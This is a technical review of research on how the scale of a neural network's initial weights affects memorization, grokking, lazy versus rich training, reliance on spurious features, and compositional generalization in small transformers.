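Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) report the largest drop in accuracy, in *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*. They trained networks with one hidden layer and no biases, most with 1,024 hidden units, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar images in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They used SGD without weight decay and usually trained until the network classified every training image correctly. They drew the first layer's weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, mostly varied σ by factors of ten, and kept the output layer at Glorot and Bengio's scale.

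With sine activations instead of ReLU, a large enough σ lowered test accuracy to chance on all three datasets, while training accuracy stayed perfect. On CIFAR-10 this happened at σ = 1.0, about 40 times the He scale for 3,072 inputs.

The reason lies in how similar two images x and x′ look to the hidden layer. If the units also have random biases, the expected dot product of their activations is proportional to

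exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖² / 2).

This is a Gaussian kernel of width 1/σ, so two images count as similar only if they are not much more than 1/σ apart. Suppose the pixels of two CIFAR images typically differ by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, which puts the images about 19 apart. Their similarity is then 0.98 for σ = 0.01, 0.15 for σ = 0.1 and about 10⁻⁸² for σ = 1. At σ = 1, each image is similar only to itself, so fitting the training images does not improve the network's predictions on new ones.

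Without biases, the expected dot product for h hidden units is

(h/2) · [exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2) − exp(−σ²‖x + x′‖²/2)].

Mehta and colleagues state a bound of h·exp(−σ²‖x − x′‖²/2) for any two inputs. The bound fails for an image x and its exact negative −x, but it holds whenever x·x′ ≥ 0, which is always true when pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

The kernel argument assumes that the first layer stays near its initial values. Mehta and colleagues checked this by freezing the layer. The network could no longer fit every training image, but its test accuracy still fell to chance at large σ. Neither a wide range of first-layer learning rates nor two extra layers prevented this drop.

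The same formula predicts how the hidden layer responds to noise. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR image by a distance of about 5.5. The similarity between the noisy and clean images in the hidden layer is then 0.998 for σ = 0.01, 0.86 for σ = 0.1 and 2 × 10⁻⁷ for σ = 1. A sine network with a moderately large σ might therefore lose accuracy on noisy images while losing little on clean ones, but nobody seems to have tested this.

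### Why ReLU networks lose less

With ReLU units, test accuracy also fell as σ grew, but it levelled off instead of collapsing. Multiplying a ReLU layer's weights by ten multiplies all its activations by ten and leaves the angles between them unchanged, so the network still represents similar images similarly.

Mehta and colleagues attribute the remaining drop to the loss function. For cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the ten class scores is p − y, where p lists the predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. A network with tiny initial weights gives every class a probability of 0.1, so all cat images produce the same gradient. With huge initial weights, the network starts out assigning nearly all the probability to one arbitrary class for each image. If it classifies one cat as a dog and another as a truck, the two gradients have a cosine similarity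 of 0.5 instead of 1, so a training step that corrects the prediction for one image improves the other prediction less.

If this is right, changing the loss should undo the harm. Mehta and colleagues suggest dividing the scores by a temperature that grows with the weights. For squared error, they suggest enlarging the target values instead.

They measure agreement between examples with

Ω = (average of gᵢ·gⱼ over pairs i ≠ j) / (average of ‖gᵢ‖)²,

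where gᵢ is the loss gradient for example i. Identical gradients give 1 and perpendicular ones give 0. They compute Ω within each class and then average over classes. The sum over all pairs equals ‖Σgᵢ‖² − Σ‖gᵢ‖², so the cost grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

As σ rose, both Ω and test accuracy fell on all three datasets. A version of Ω that uses hidden activations instead of gradients was higher for convolutional networks than for fully connected ones, and dropped when the training labels were random. These are correlations, since Mehta and colleagues did not vary alignment separately from other factors. They also mention a "sweet spot" for σ, below which smaller weights no longer helped.

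### Grokking

Large initial weights can also delay generalization instead of preventing it. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does badly on test data until much later. Researchers first saw this on small arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers modulo a prime, where the network trains on some of the pairs and is tested on the rest. The split is random, so the test data is in-distribution.

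Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced grokking on other tasks by enlarging the initial weights and shrinking the training set. A ReLU network trained on 1,000 MNIST digits fitted them quickly but improved on test digits much later. Another network, trained on 1,000 film reviews with initial weights six times PyTorch's default, fitted the training data within about 100 steps but began to generalize only after about 1,000 steps. There was no such delay when the initial weights were at the default scale.

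Their explanation uses the weight norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weights. They trained networks while rescaling the weights to a fixed norm after every step. As that norm increased, the training loss fell and then stayed near zero, while the test loss fell and then rose again. A network that starts with a norm w₀ above the best value w_c soon fits the training data, after which mainly weight decay shrinks it. If decay shrinks the norm at a rate γ, reaching w_c takes a time of

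ln(w₀/w_c) / γ.

In a small regression task, networks with doubled initial weights never generalized without weight decay. They generalized late with a little weight decay and sooner with more. Networks with halved initial weights always generalized quickly. However, a smaller norm was not always better, since the best fixed norm was about that of PyTorch's default initialization. More training data widened the range of norms that worked.

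Later work disputed whether the weight norm itself causes the delay. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, kept the large initial weights of the MNIST experiment and reduced only the network's output scale, and the delay disappeared. They argue that large initial weights delay generalization by making early training lazy. They also produced grokking without weight decay, in a network whose weight norm rose during training.

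In *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025), Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau replaced weight decay with other penalties, such as one on the sum of absolute weights. Networks still grokked, in some cases while their norm grew. In *Deep Grokking* (2024), networks of different depths had nearly the same norm throughout training but generalized very differently. By contrast, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five networks of the same width began to generalize at similar norms. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) called the causal link between norm and generalization unclear.

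In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested how weight norm affects generalization on modular addition. They recorded the norm at which a freely trained network began to generalize, then held other networks at a multiple ρ of that norm throughout training. Between ρ = 0.85 and 1.15, the networks generalized at every norm, but the time they took to do so grew in proportion to e^(7.5ρ), so a 10% larger norm roughly doubled it. Adding layer normalization changed this effect.

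The result most relevant to initialization comes from a control experiment in which Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, after the network had memorized the training data, and then continued training. This changed the time to generalize by no more than about 15%, because the weight norm soon returned to its usual course. A one-time change in scale may therefore matter little when weight decay is strong. But their decay shrank the weights by 0.1% per step, 200 times as fast as with a learning rate of 0.01 and λ = 0.0005. Under weaker decay, large initial weights could affect accuracy throughout a normal training run.

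### Image classifiers that prefer lazy training

Fully connected networks often do no better on images with rich training than with lazy training, though they should if small initial weights help by making training richer. Geiger and colleagues compared the two regimes by training networks on 10,000 images sorted into two groups and changing the output scale.

| Network | Images | Better regime |
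|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST digits | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Handwritten letters | Lazy |
| Fully connected | Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Lazy |
| Fully connected | CIFAR-10 | Lazy |
| Fully connected | MNIST, ten leading principal components | Rich, slightly |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | Rich |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | Unclear, best in between |

At extremely small output scales, test error rose sharply and the trained networks differed much more from one another.

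Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*. Rich training builds a function from relatively few distinct ReLU units, each of which adds a kink, while lazy training uses many units and produces a smoother function. Sparsity helps if only a few input directions matter, but hurts if the correct function changes gently in every direction.

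They worked this out for networks with one hidden layer that learn a random function on a sphere in d dimensions. With n training examples, the squared error falls as n^(−β). For a very smooth function,

β = 2 + 2/(d − 1) in the lazy regime and β = 1 + 3/(d − 1) in the rich regime.

In 11 dimensions, doubling the training data divides the error by about 4.6 with lazy training and 2.5 with rich training. For a rough enough function, the error falls at the same rate with both. Petrini and colleagues derived these rates from scaling arguments and checked them in simulations.

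Photographs have a similar smoothness, since shifting or stretching an object slightly doesn't change what it is. Petrini and colleagues found that the outputs of fully connected networks varied more under small deformations after rich training than after lazy training. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing robustness, because MNIST-C includes shifted, rotated and rescaled digits. The result counts against small initial weights, at least for fully connected networks. However, a network whose outputs are stable under tiny deformations may still misclassify images with larger ones.

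### Laziness versus leftover randomness

Large initial weights hurt fully connected networks in Mehta and Liu's experiments, even though they make training lazy, which appears to suit these networks. The most likely reason is that large weights also give the untrained network large random outputs, which training corrects on the training images but not fully on new ones. Geiger and colleagues removed this problem by subtracting the untrained network's output from the trained one's.

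*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) tested that subtraction on CIFAR-10. The subtraction sped up training and improved accuracy for fully connected networks, even at a standard initialization scale. It also helped convolutional networks that flatten their final feature maps into one vector, but made little difference to those that average each map over all positions.

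Smaller initial weights helped in the MNIST sweep by Izmailov and colleagues. A better explanation than richer training is that less randomness from initialization remained after training. Richer training probably wasn't the reason, since fully connected networks tend to do better on MNIST with lazy training. The largest weights may also have made training fail.

### Infinitely wide networks

Lee and colleagues also compared ordinary networks with the kernel methods that correspond to infinitely wide networks. For fully connected networks, the kernels were more accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, even when the ordinary networks were trained with weight decay, a large learning rate or early stopping. Averaging the predictions of several trained networks removed this difference, which suggests that the ordinary networks were less accurate mainly because of random variation between runs.

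Convolutional networks that averaged over positions were more accurate than their kernels, though preprocessing the images narrowed the gap to one or two percentage points. Networks that flattened their feature maps were at first less accurate than their kernels, but combining weight decay with early stopping raised the networks' accuracy by 10 to 15 points, above that of the kernels.

Lee and colleagues ran these comparisons on clean images, and the ranking could change on corrupted ones. Off-data directions remain a problem at infinite width. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the simplest infinite-width kernel computes the similarity between two images from their lengths and the angle between them. Noise in off-data directions makes an image longer and turns it away from all the training images. With enough noise, its similarities to the training images are nearly equal except for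 the effect of those images' lengths, so the prediction hardly depends on what the noisy image shows. Without biases or regularization, smaller initial weights would not help, because they multiply every similarity by the same factor, which leaves the kernel's predictions unchanged.

### How much features change and how useful they are

In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) question whether more feature learning means better generalization. They distinguish the strength of feature learning, which is how much a network's internal features change, from its quality, which they define as the kernel's test error minus the network's.

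The benefit depended on the task. On artificial functions in which complicated terms build on simpler ones, networks beat their kernels by orders of magnitude with more than about 1,000 training examples. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network and its kernel improved at similar rates up to about 10,000 examples, the training set size Geiger and colleagues used.

The strength of feature learning did not reliably indicate its quality. On CIFAR-10, the tangent kernel of a convolutional network changed about as much with random labels as with true ones, although a network trained on random labels can't generalize. On the artificial functions, the kernel changed more with true labels than with random ones, but multiplying the output by 100 removed this difference with little effect on test error.

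A completely lazy network would perform as badly as its kernel on these functions, so the rescaled network must still have learned something useful. Either a small change in the right direction is enough, or the measure doesn't capture the changes that improve performance.

### When a network trains twice

The best initial scale can also depend on a later task. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory of diagonal linear networks to two rounds of training. The network learns a pretraining task, then keeps its first layer, resets its output weights to a value γ and learns a second task.

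Of all the coefficients that fit the second task, training selects those with the smallest total penalty. The penalty has the same form as in the single-task theory of Woodworth and colleagues, except that each feature has its own scale √k/4 in place of the shared α². A larger √k makes a feature cheaper to use. For each feature,

√k = 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (β/c)²)) + γ².

Here c is the overall size of the original initial weights, and β is the feature's coefficient after pretraining. The balance λ ranges from −1, when all the initial weight is in the second layer, to 1, when all of it is in the first layer.

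Suppose γ = 0, and compare a feature with β = 1 to one that pretraining left at β = 0. With c = 0.001 and balanced layers, the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is about 13 times as large on the unused feature as on the pretrained one, so training favors features learned in pretraining. With c = 10, the two penalties are nearly equal, and pretraining has almost no influence on what the network learns next.

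When the first layer starts with smaller weights than the second, the network relies less on pretraining. With c = 0.001 and λ = −0.9, the ratio drops from 13 to about 4. But the network also becomes better at picking out a few of the pretrained features. In the calculations and simulations of Anguita and colleagues, the smaller first-layer weights hurt performance when the second task needed all the pretrained features and helped when it needed only a tenth of them. No setting maximizes both the bias toward pretrained features and the bias toward sparse solutions, so an intermediate one can be best. Anguita and colleagues also found that initialization affected fine-tuning in a ResNet.

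These results are for new data from the second task's distribution. Anguita and colleagues cite earlier work in which training every layer on the second task, rather than only the output layer, improved accuracy on that distribution but could lower it on shifted data.

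## Do small initial weights make a network rely on spurious features?

Small initial weights tend to make a network learn simple features first, and a spurious feature is often simpler than the stable one. Whether the network still relies on the spurious feature after training depends largely on how often that feature fails to predict the label in the training data and how long training lasts.

Simplicity bias is a network's tendency to fit its training data with simple features even when more complicated ones would work as well or better. For example, if a network with a strong simplicity bias is trained on photos of camels on sand, it will probably learn to detect the sand, because that takes little more than checking a picture's average colour, while detecting a camel requires recognizing shapes.

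The same bias helps when the simple feature is the stable one, as in the two-feature calculation, or when some labels are wrong. In *Lazy vs hasty*, George, Lajoie and Baratin (2022) gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. Ordinary training fitted the correctly labelled images first and reached a lower test loss than lazy training.

### Why a small start strengthens the bias

In a two-layer network, tiny initial weights make the hidden units align with a few directions early in training. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (Tsoy and Konstantinov, 2024) proves that units pointing in the few fastest-growing directions come to dominate the network, and that these directions don't depend on its width.

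Smaller initial weights give the fastest-growing features more time to outgrow the others. Suppose two features start at size σ and grow exponentially, the second at 80% of the first one's rate. When the first reaches size 1, the second has reached σ^0.2, which is 0.63 for σ = 0.1, 0.25 for σ = 0.001 and 0.06 for σ = 10⁻⁶. By then the first feature may fit most of the data, which leaves little error to drive the second one's growth.

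Some networks never learn more than the simple solution. In *Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2021) studied networks with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative sums instead of setting them to zero. They assumed that a linear rule can separate the classes and that every training input x has a mirror image −x with the opposite label. Under these assumptions, a network with small initial weights is still a linear classifier when training ends. In this case, the linear classifier also has the largest possible margin. But they also showed that adding three points to any linearly separable dataset can lead the network to a linear classifier with a smaller margin than the network could have reached.

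*Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) gives a similar result for regression. Under a restricted model of the data, a ReLU network of any width with small initial weights ends up close to ordinary linear regression once the number of training examples exceeds roughly d³ log d, where d is the input dimension.

All these theorems assume very small initial weights, so they don't establish whether starting at, for example, a third of the He scale would noticeably strengthen the bias.

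### Colour versus digits

In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) tested shortcut learning on a version of Colored-MNIST, a dataset in which colour predicts the label. Each input was an MNIST digit with an extra column of pixels in a single grey level, which served as the "colour". The network had to output a number between 0 and 1 proportional to the digit. The colour was also proportional to the digit, except in 3% of the training images, where it was random. A network could therefore do well either by learning a simple linear rule for the colour or by recognizing the digit.

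Two test sets distinguished these strategies. In one, the colour matched the label and the digit was random, while in the other, the digit matched the label and the colour was random.

Teney and colleagues trained small fully connected networks, with layers of 64 units, for 10,000 steps of Adam. They compared several activation functions φ and placed a constant α, the prefactor, inside each one, so that a hidden layer computed

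φ(α(Wx + b)).

With tanh, Gaussian and sine activations, the networks learned the colour more easily when α was small. They learned the digit best at an intermediate α and less well at larger α, especially with sine.

Tanh and sine are nearly straight lines close to zero, so a small α makes the untrained network almost linear, which suits the colour rule. A larger α makes the output vary more rapidly with the input. Teney and colleagues measured this by sampling the untrained network's output along lines through the input space and checking how well the resulting sequence compressed. They argue that a network generalizes best when its initial complexity matches that of the task, and that recognizing digits needs a medium level of complexity.

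Teney and colleagues plot the scores but don't list the values. Their "accuracy" is 1 minus the mean absolute error. They treat 0.5 as chance, but a network that always outputs 0.5 would score about 0.72 if all ten digits are equally common.

A prefactor α is close to a change in initialization scale, but it also changes the effective learning rate. The effective weights are W′ = αW, so they start α times as large. The gradient for W is α times the gradient for W′, and any step in W moves W′ by α times as much. With plain gradient descent, the prefactor is therefore equivalent to multiplying the hidden layers' initial weights and biases by α and their learning rate by α². With Adam, whose step size depends little on the gradient's scale, the effective learning rate is multiplied by about α. The output layer has no prefactor, so the balance between layers changes too.

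ReLU behaves differently because scaling a hidden layer's weights and biases only scales its outputs, so an untrained ReLU network is equally simple at every scale. Layer normalization largely removes the effect of weight scale for the other activations too. Initialization scale can still change how a ReLU network trains, but the colour experiment is not evidence that this affects shortcut learning.

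The influence of the starting point can also fade. In preliminary experiments, Teney and colleagues trained networks on a rapidly varying function and then on a slowly varying one. Tanh networks kept traces of the first function longer than ReLU networks did, but the traces disappeared with enough training.

### A shortcut in the XOR problem

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives a proof for ReLU networks that start from small weights. Each input has d entries, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if x₁ and x₂ differ and −1 if they are equal (exclusive or, XOR). The third entry, x₃, is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of the examples. All other entries are random.

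The network has one hidden layer. Each unit's incoming weight vector starts with length θ, and its output weight starts at θ or −θ. SGD trains both layers on the logistic loss, with a fresh batch at every step. The theorem requires θ to shrink as d grows, and λ to be much smaller than 1/log d, so the exceptions become rarer as d grows. Accuracy then approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut agrees with the label and 0% on the exceptions. This happens even when the network trains on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR without the shortcut.

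Training begins with a very short phase in which each unit's shortcut weight takes on the same sign as its output weight. The shortcut weight then grows exponentially until the network copies x₃ on nearly every input. Learning XOR starts more slowly because neither x₁ nor x₂ alone predicts the label. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the initial push on the XOR weights is smaller than the push on the shortcut weight by a factor of √d, which is 10 when d = 100.

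In the last and longest phase, the shortcut makes XOR harder to learn in two ways. First, most examples already have a low loss, so they produce only small gradients. Second, the large shortcut weight mostly determines whether each ReLU is active, so x₁ and x₂ can rarely switch units on and off, which the network needs to compute XOR.

The proof doesn't compare small initial weights with large ones. LaBonte and Muthukumar's main simulations use θ = 0.01, about 1/140 of the length, √2, that He initialization would give each weight vector. Further simulations go down to θ = 0.0001 and track the strength of each feature and the margins on the two groups of examples. No simulation uses a θ above 0.01, so they don't show whether a standard scale would reduce reliance on the shortcut.

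### The feature learned first and the feature used at the end

If exceptions are common enough, the network can learn XOR later. In simulations with d = 100 and a larger λ, several units began to learn XOR around step 500, and the network eventually classified both groups correctly. Some units specialized in XOR and others in the shortcut, which the network retained.

LaBonte and Muthukumar explain this with simplified equations for a single unit. The shortcut weight stops growing when the network's confidence in the shortcut matches its reliability, at a margin of γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ). The exceptions still have a high loss, so they keep pushing the network towards XOR. If the XOR weights have strength s₀ at that point, they overtake the shortcut after a further time of

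ln(√γ* / s₀) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*),

where time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate.

Dividing all the initial weights by 10 makes s₀ about 10 times smaller, and the shortcut also takes longer to grow. With a learning rate of 0.05, these two effects together delay the crossover by about 230 steps if λ = 0.1 and 600 steps if λ = 0.01. In this simplified model, a network with smaller initial weights still learns the stable feature, but later.

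Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, studied features that are harder to learn than XOR, such as the product of ten entries. Their theory implies that once a network has learned the shortcut as well as it can, the gradient for the stable feature falls to 4λ(1 − λ) of its value without a shortcut, where λ is the fraction of examples in which the shortcut disagrees with the label. The gradient falls to 36% for λ = 0.1 and 4% for λ = 0.01. With fresh data at every step, their networks still learned the stable feature perfectly when the shortcut agreed with the label in 99% of examples.

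These networks also kept the shortcut in their hidden layers. Retraining only the output layer on data without the spurious correlation made them rely less on the shortcut, mainly by reducing the output weights of the shortcut units. The networks learned both features at the same time when both could be built up from simpler parts.

Delays in learning the stable feature matter more because real datasets are finite. Qiu and colleagues found that networks that learned the stable feature more slowly also performed worse when data were limited. A network can memorize the few training examples that the spurious feature gets wrong instead of learning the stable feature, after which little training error remains to correct. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) suggests this as a reason larger networks did worse on minority groups even as their average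 accuracy improved. A delay from small initial weights could become permanent in the same way, but the study varied network size, not initialization scale.

However, longer training is not always better. Tsoy and Konstantinov show that simplicity bias can become stronger late in training on data with an XOR-like pattern. They suggest that features from the middle of training may transfer better to shifted data, and their experiments on MNIST digits paired with CIFAR-10 images support this.

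### How many input directions each regime uses

If small initial weights strengthen simplicity bias by making training rich, lazy networks should depend on more features than rich ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) looked for simplicity bias in both regimes in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They consider data in which one input separates the classes linearly, others separate them only nonlinearly, and all inputs are independent given the label. For an infinitely wide network, they prove that if rich training converges and some technical conditions hold, the resulting classifier uses only the linearly separating input. They prove that lazy training also gives predictions that depend only on this input, but only for one much narrower dataset.

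They then trained networks with 100 hidden units on features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet-50. For each network, they looked for a few directions in the 2,048-dimensional feature space that determined its predictions. To check whether they did, they kept an image's values along those directions and replaced the rest with another image's. The table shows accuracy before and after the replacement.

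| Dataset | Directions, rich | Accuracy, rich | Directions, lazy | Accuracy, lazy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% → 89.9% | 1 | 92.8% → 90.1% |
| Imagenette, all classes | 10 | 79.5% → 75.9% | 15 | 80.0% → 68.3% |
| Waterbirds | 3 | 91.9% → 91.5% | 6 | 90.5% → 89.7% |
| MNIST digit with CIFAR picture | 1 | 99.7% → 94.2% | 2 | 99.7% → 99.5% |

(Imagenette is a small subset of ImageNet, and Waterbirds contains land and water birds on land or water backgrounds.)

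Rich and lazy networks both depended on very few directions, with rich networks depending on the same number as lazy ones or fewer. The counts are not strictly comparable, because Morwani and colleagues found the directions differently in each regime. For rich networks, they took the leading directions of the first-layer weights. The first-layer weights of lazy networks had no such leading directions, so they searched for directions that preserved the network's predictions.

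Using fewer directions can help or hurt under distribution shift. A network that uses one direction is unaffected by changes in the others, but fails completely if that direction's relationship with the label reverses. A network that averages five equally reliable directions would still usually be right if one reversed. Averaging the five also reduces independent noise by a factor of √5.

Morwani and colleagues found a benefit of this kind by training a second network on only the directions that the first had ignored. With Gaussian noise added to the ResNet features, averaging the two networks' outputs gave much better accuracy than averaging the outputs of two networks trained in the usual way. But they did not test whether lazy networks withstand shifts better than rich ones. Knowing how many directions a network uses also isn't enough to tell whether it relies on the bird or the background.

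### Worst-group accuracy

Researchers usually measure reliance on a spurious feature with worst-group accuracy. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) defines this as the lowest accuracy across groups, where each group is one combination of label and spurious feature, such as water birds on land. No experiment appears to have varied initialization scale and reported worst-group accuracy.

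The closest test of this question is by George and colleagues, who changed how lazily a ResNet-18 trained by multiplying the change in its output since initialization by 0.5, 1 or 100. On Waterbirds, the spurious feature was the background. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognize blond hair and the spurious feature was gender, since 24% of the women were blond but only 2% of the men. They tested the networks on balanced sets of images and tracked accuracy separately for images with and without the spurious correlation.

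Early in training, the laziest network was the most accurate on the balanced test images. Among networks with the same accuracy on training images that fitted the spurious pattern, the lazy one did better on those that didn't. Later, the three networks reached similar accuracy, and on Waterbirds the less lazy ones were slightly ahead. Laziness therefore reduced reliance on the shortcut during training but gave no clear advantage at the end.

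Enlarging the initial weights, which also adds leftover randomness, might have the same temporary benefit. Waterbirds would be a poor dataset for testing this. It is so small that George and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, in which only the new output layer had random weights. CelebA has enough images to train a network from scratch, so an experimenter could vary the initial scale of every layer.

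## Do small initial weights help transformers with unseen combinations?

In experiments on small arithmetic tasks, transformers with very small initial weights learned to combine familiar operations in new ways, while those with standard initial weights memorized the combinations in their training data. In a later experiment on a similar task, however, standard initial weights worked most reliably, as long as training included the right amount of weight decay.

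A transformer is the kind of network used in today's large language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, such as words or numbers, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Attention layers then copy information from one position in the sequence to another, and fully connected layers process each position separately.

### The anchor-function task

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization is Critical to Whether Transformers Fit Composite Functions*, trained transformers on sequences of nine numbers. The numbers 1 to 4 are "anchors", which stand for operations. Anchor 1 adds 5, anchor 2 adds 1, anchor 3 subtracts 2 and anchor 4 subtracts 8. Each sequence contains two anchors side by side, and the network has to apply them in order to the number just before them, ignoring everything else. For the sequence

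52, 33, 36, 2, 4, 78, 92, 24, 58

the correct answer is 36 + 1 − 8 = 29.

The four anchors form 16 ordered pairs, and training included every pair except 4 followed by 3. Replacing "2, 4" with "4, 3" in the sequence above therefore tests the network on two operations from training in an order that training left out. If the network has learned what each anchor does, it applies them in turn and answers 36 − 8 − 2 = 26.

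A network can also fit the training data by memorizing what each pair does. If it ignores the order within a pair, it could get the right answer too, because order makes no difference to addition and subtraction. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues gave the reversed pair a false rule during training, so that 3 followed by 4 subtracted 6 instead of 10. A network that treats the two orders as the same pair then subtracts 6 and answers 30.

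### Composing or memorizing

Zhang and colleagues drew each weight from a normal distribution with standard deviation n^(−γ), where n is the number of inputs to the layer, so a larger γ means smaller weights. Their main networks had one attention head, two to six layers and embeddings of 400 numbers. At γ = 0.5, the standard deviation is the common default of 1/√n, or 0.05 for a layer with 400 inputs. At γ = 0.8, it is 0.0083 for the same layer, a sixth as large. A two-layer network composed the operations at γ = 0.8 but gave the memorized answer at γ = 0.5. With even larger initial weights, deep networks did poorly on familiar pairs as well.

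For each random seed, they trained networks with nine learning rates and reported the highest accuracy for each type of answer. The results therefore show which solutions a network can reach at a given scale, but they may overstate how reliably a single training run reaches them.

In *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with a ten-layer version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They dropped the false rule and held out both orders of the last two anchors. With weight decay fixed at 0.01, the largest initial weights gave poor accuracy even on familiar pairs. Intermediate weights gave good accuracy on familiar pairs only, and small weights gave good accuracy on unseen pairs too. Stronger weight decay also moved networks towards composing, as did a higher learning rate in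 the 2024 experiments.

### How small weights might favour composing

Zhang and colleagues traced how attention moves information through two-layer networks. In a memorizing network, the first layer merges the two anchors, and the second brings in the number they apply to. The last fully connected layer has to store an answer for each combination of pair and number. In a composing network, the first layer copies the number to both anchor positions, where the network computes each anchor's effect separately. The second layer combines the results.

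The 2025 paper also compared outputs after blocking the information from the second anchor. Inputs with the same intermediate result, such as 30 − 2 and 36 − 8, produced similar outputs in composing networks but mostly did not in memorizing networks.

Their explanation is that small initial weights must grow before the network can fit anything, and that hidden units start out clustered around a few directions (condensation). Learning four operations requires less growth than learning ten unordered pairs, so the network learns the operations. With large initial weights, training is lazy and the network can memorize the pairs instead.

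The networks that composed had weights with a simpler structure. Their attention matrices used fewer directions, and their embeddings arranged the numbers in a regular order. This correlation doesn't show that the simpler structure caused them to compose. A stronger test would be to force the same structure on a network with large initial weights and check whether it then composes.

The preference does not require attention. In *An Analysis for Reasoning Bias of Language Models with Small Initialization*, Yao, Zhang and Xu (2025) found it in a simpler model that has only embeddings and fully connected layers. With small initial weights, the embeddings of anchors with similar numerical values quickly became similar, which gave the network an orderly representation of the operations.

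### The cost to memorization

If small initial weights favour general rules, exceptions should be harder to learn. Zhang and colleagues tested this by giving more and more pairs false rules. Networks with smaller initial weights (γ = 0.8) needed more passes through the data as the number of exceptions grew, while networks with larger ones (γ = 0.5) needed about the same number throughout. When only the anchor pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1) had a false rule, networks with small weights were slow to learn those pairs as well as (1, 1) and (2, 2).

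The networks did eventually fit the exceptions, so the drawback here is slower learning. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger preference for rules may weaken a model's memory for specific facts. They suggest letting such a model look facts up in an external database.

### A task where the standard scale works best

*Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (Ali, 2026) used a similar task with 16 starting values and eight anchors. Each anchor stands for a random permutation, a fixed shuffling of the 16 values, and the network has to apply two of them in order. The transformers had two layers and embeddings of 64 numbers. They were trained on 45 of the 64 ordered pairs of anchors and tested on the other 19.

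In a grid of initialization scales and weight decay strengths, accuracy on unseen pairs peaked at 0.90, with γ = 0.8 and a weight decay of 0.001. Without weight decay, accuracy was 0.13–0.17 at every scale. Ali calls this chance level, although guessing at random among 16 values would score only 0.06. Accuracy also collapsed for all γ of 0.7 and above when weight decay was 0.003 or more.

Ali's initial standard deviation is γ/√n, so a larger γ means larger weights, whereas a larger γ in Zhang's work means smaller weights. The table converts both to the same units.

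| Experiment | γ in the paper | Initial standard deviation | Relative to 1/√n | Result on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 400 inputs | 0.5 | 0.050 | 1.0 | Memorized answer |
| Zhang, 400 inputs | 0.8 | 0.0083 | 0.17 | Composed answer |
| Ali, 64 inputs | 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.5 | Mean accuracy 0.64 |
| Ali, 64 inputs | 0.7 | 0.088 | 0.7 | Mean accuracy 0.85 |
| Ali, 64 inputs | 1.1 | 0.138 | 1.1 | Mean accuracy 0.97 |

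Ali's "moderate" scales are therefore close to the standard one. Relative to 1/√n, Ali's smallest scale in the table is three times Zhang's smallest. The results conflict most clearly at the standard scale, where Zhang's networks memorized and Ali's composed.

Each of Ali's means in the table comes from 12 seeds. At γ = 1.1, all 12 reached an accuracy of at least 0.84. At γ = 0.5, 8 of 12 exceeded 0.5, and the other four scored between 0.18 and 0.27. Some seeds at γ = 0.5 reached 0.99, so networks with that setting could learn to compose, but less reliably. If the two settings were equally reliable, all four failures would occur at γ = 0.5 about 5% of the time, so more seeds would be useful.

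Ali also found that the networks that generalized best had attention matrices of intermediate complexity early in training. Networks with more complex matrices memorized the training data, and those with simpler ones had too much weight decay to learn the task well.

### When weight decay is applied

Ali next applied weight decay for only 5,000 of the 20,000 training steps and quadrupled its strength to keep the total decay the same. All these runs used γ = 0.8.

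| Steps with weight decay | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.15 |
| 0–5,000 | 0.15 |
| 100–5,100 | 0.61 |
| 400–5,400 | 0.93 |
| 5,000–10,000 | 0.93 |
| 15,000–20,000 | 0.74 |
| All, at a quarter of the strength | 0.91 |

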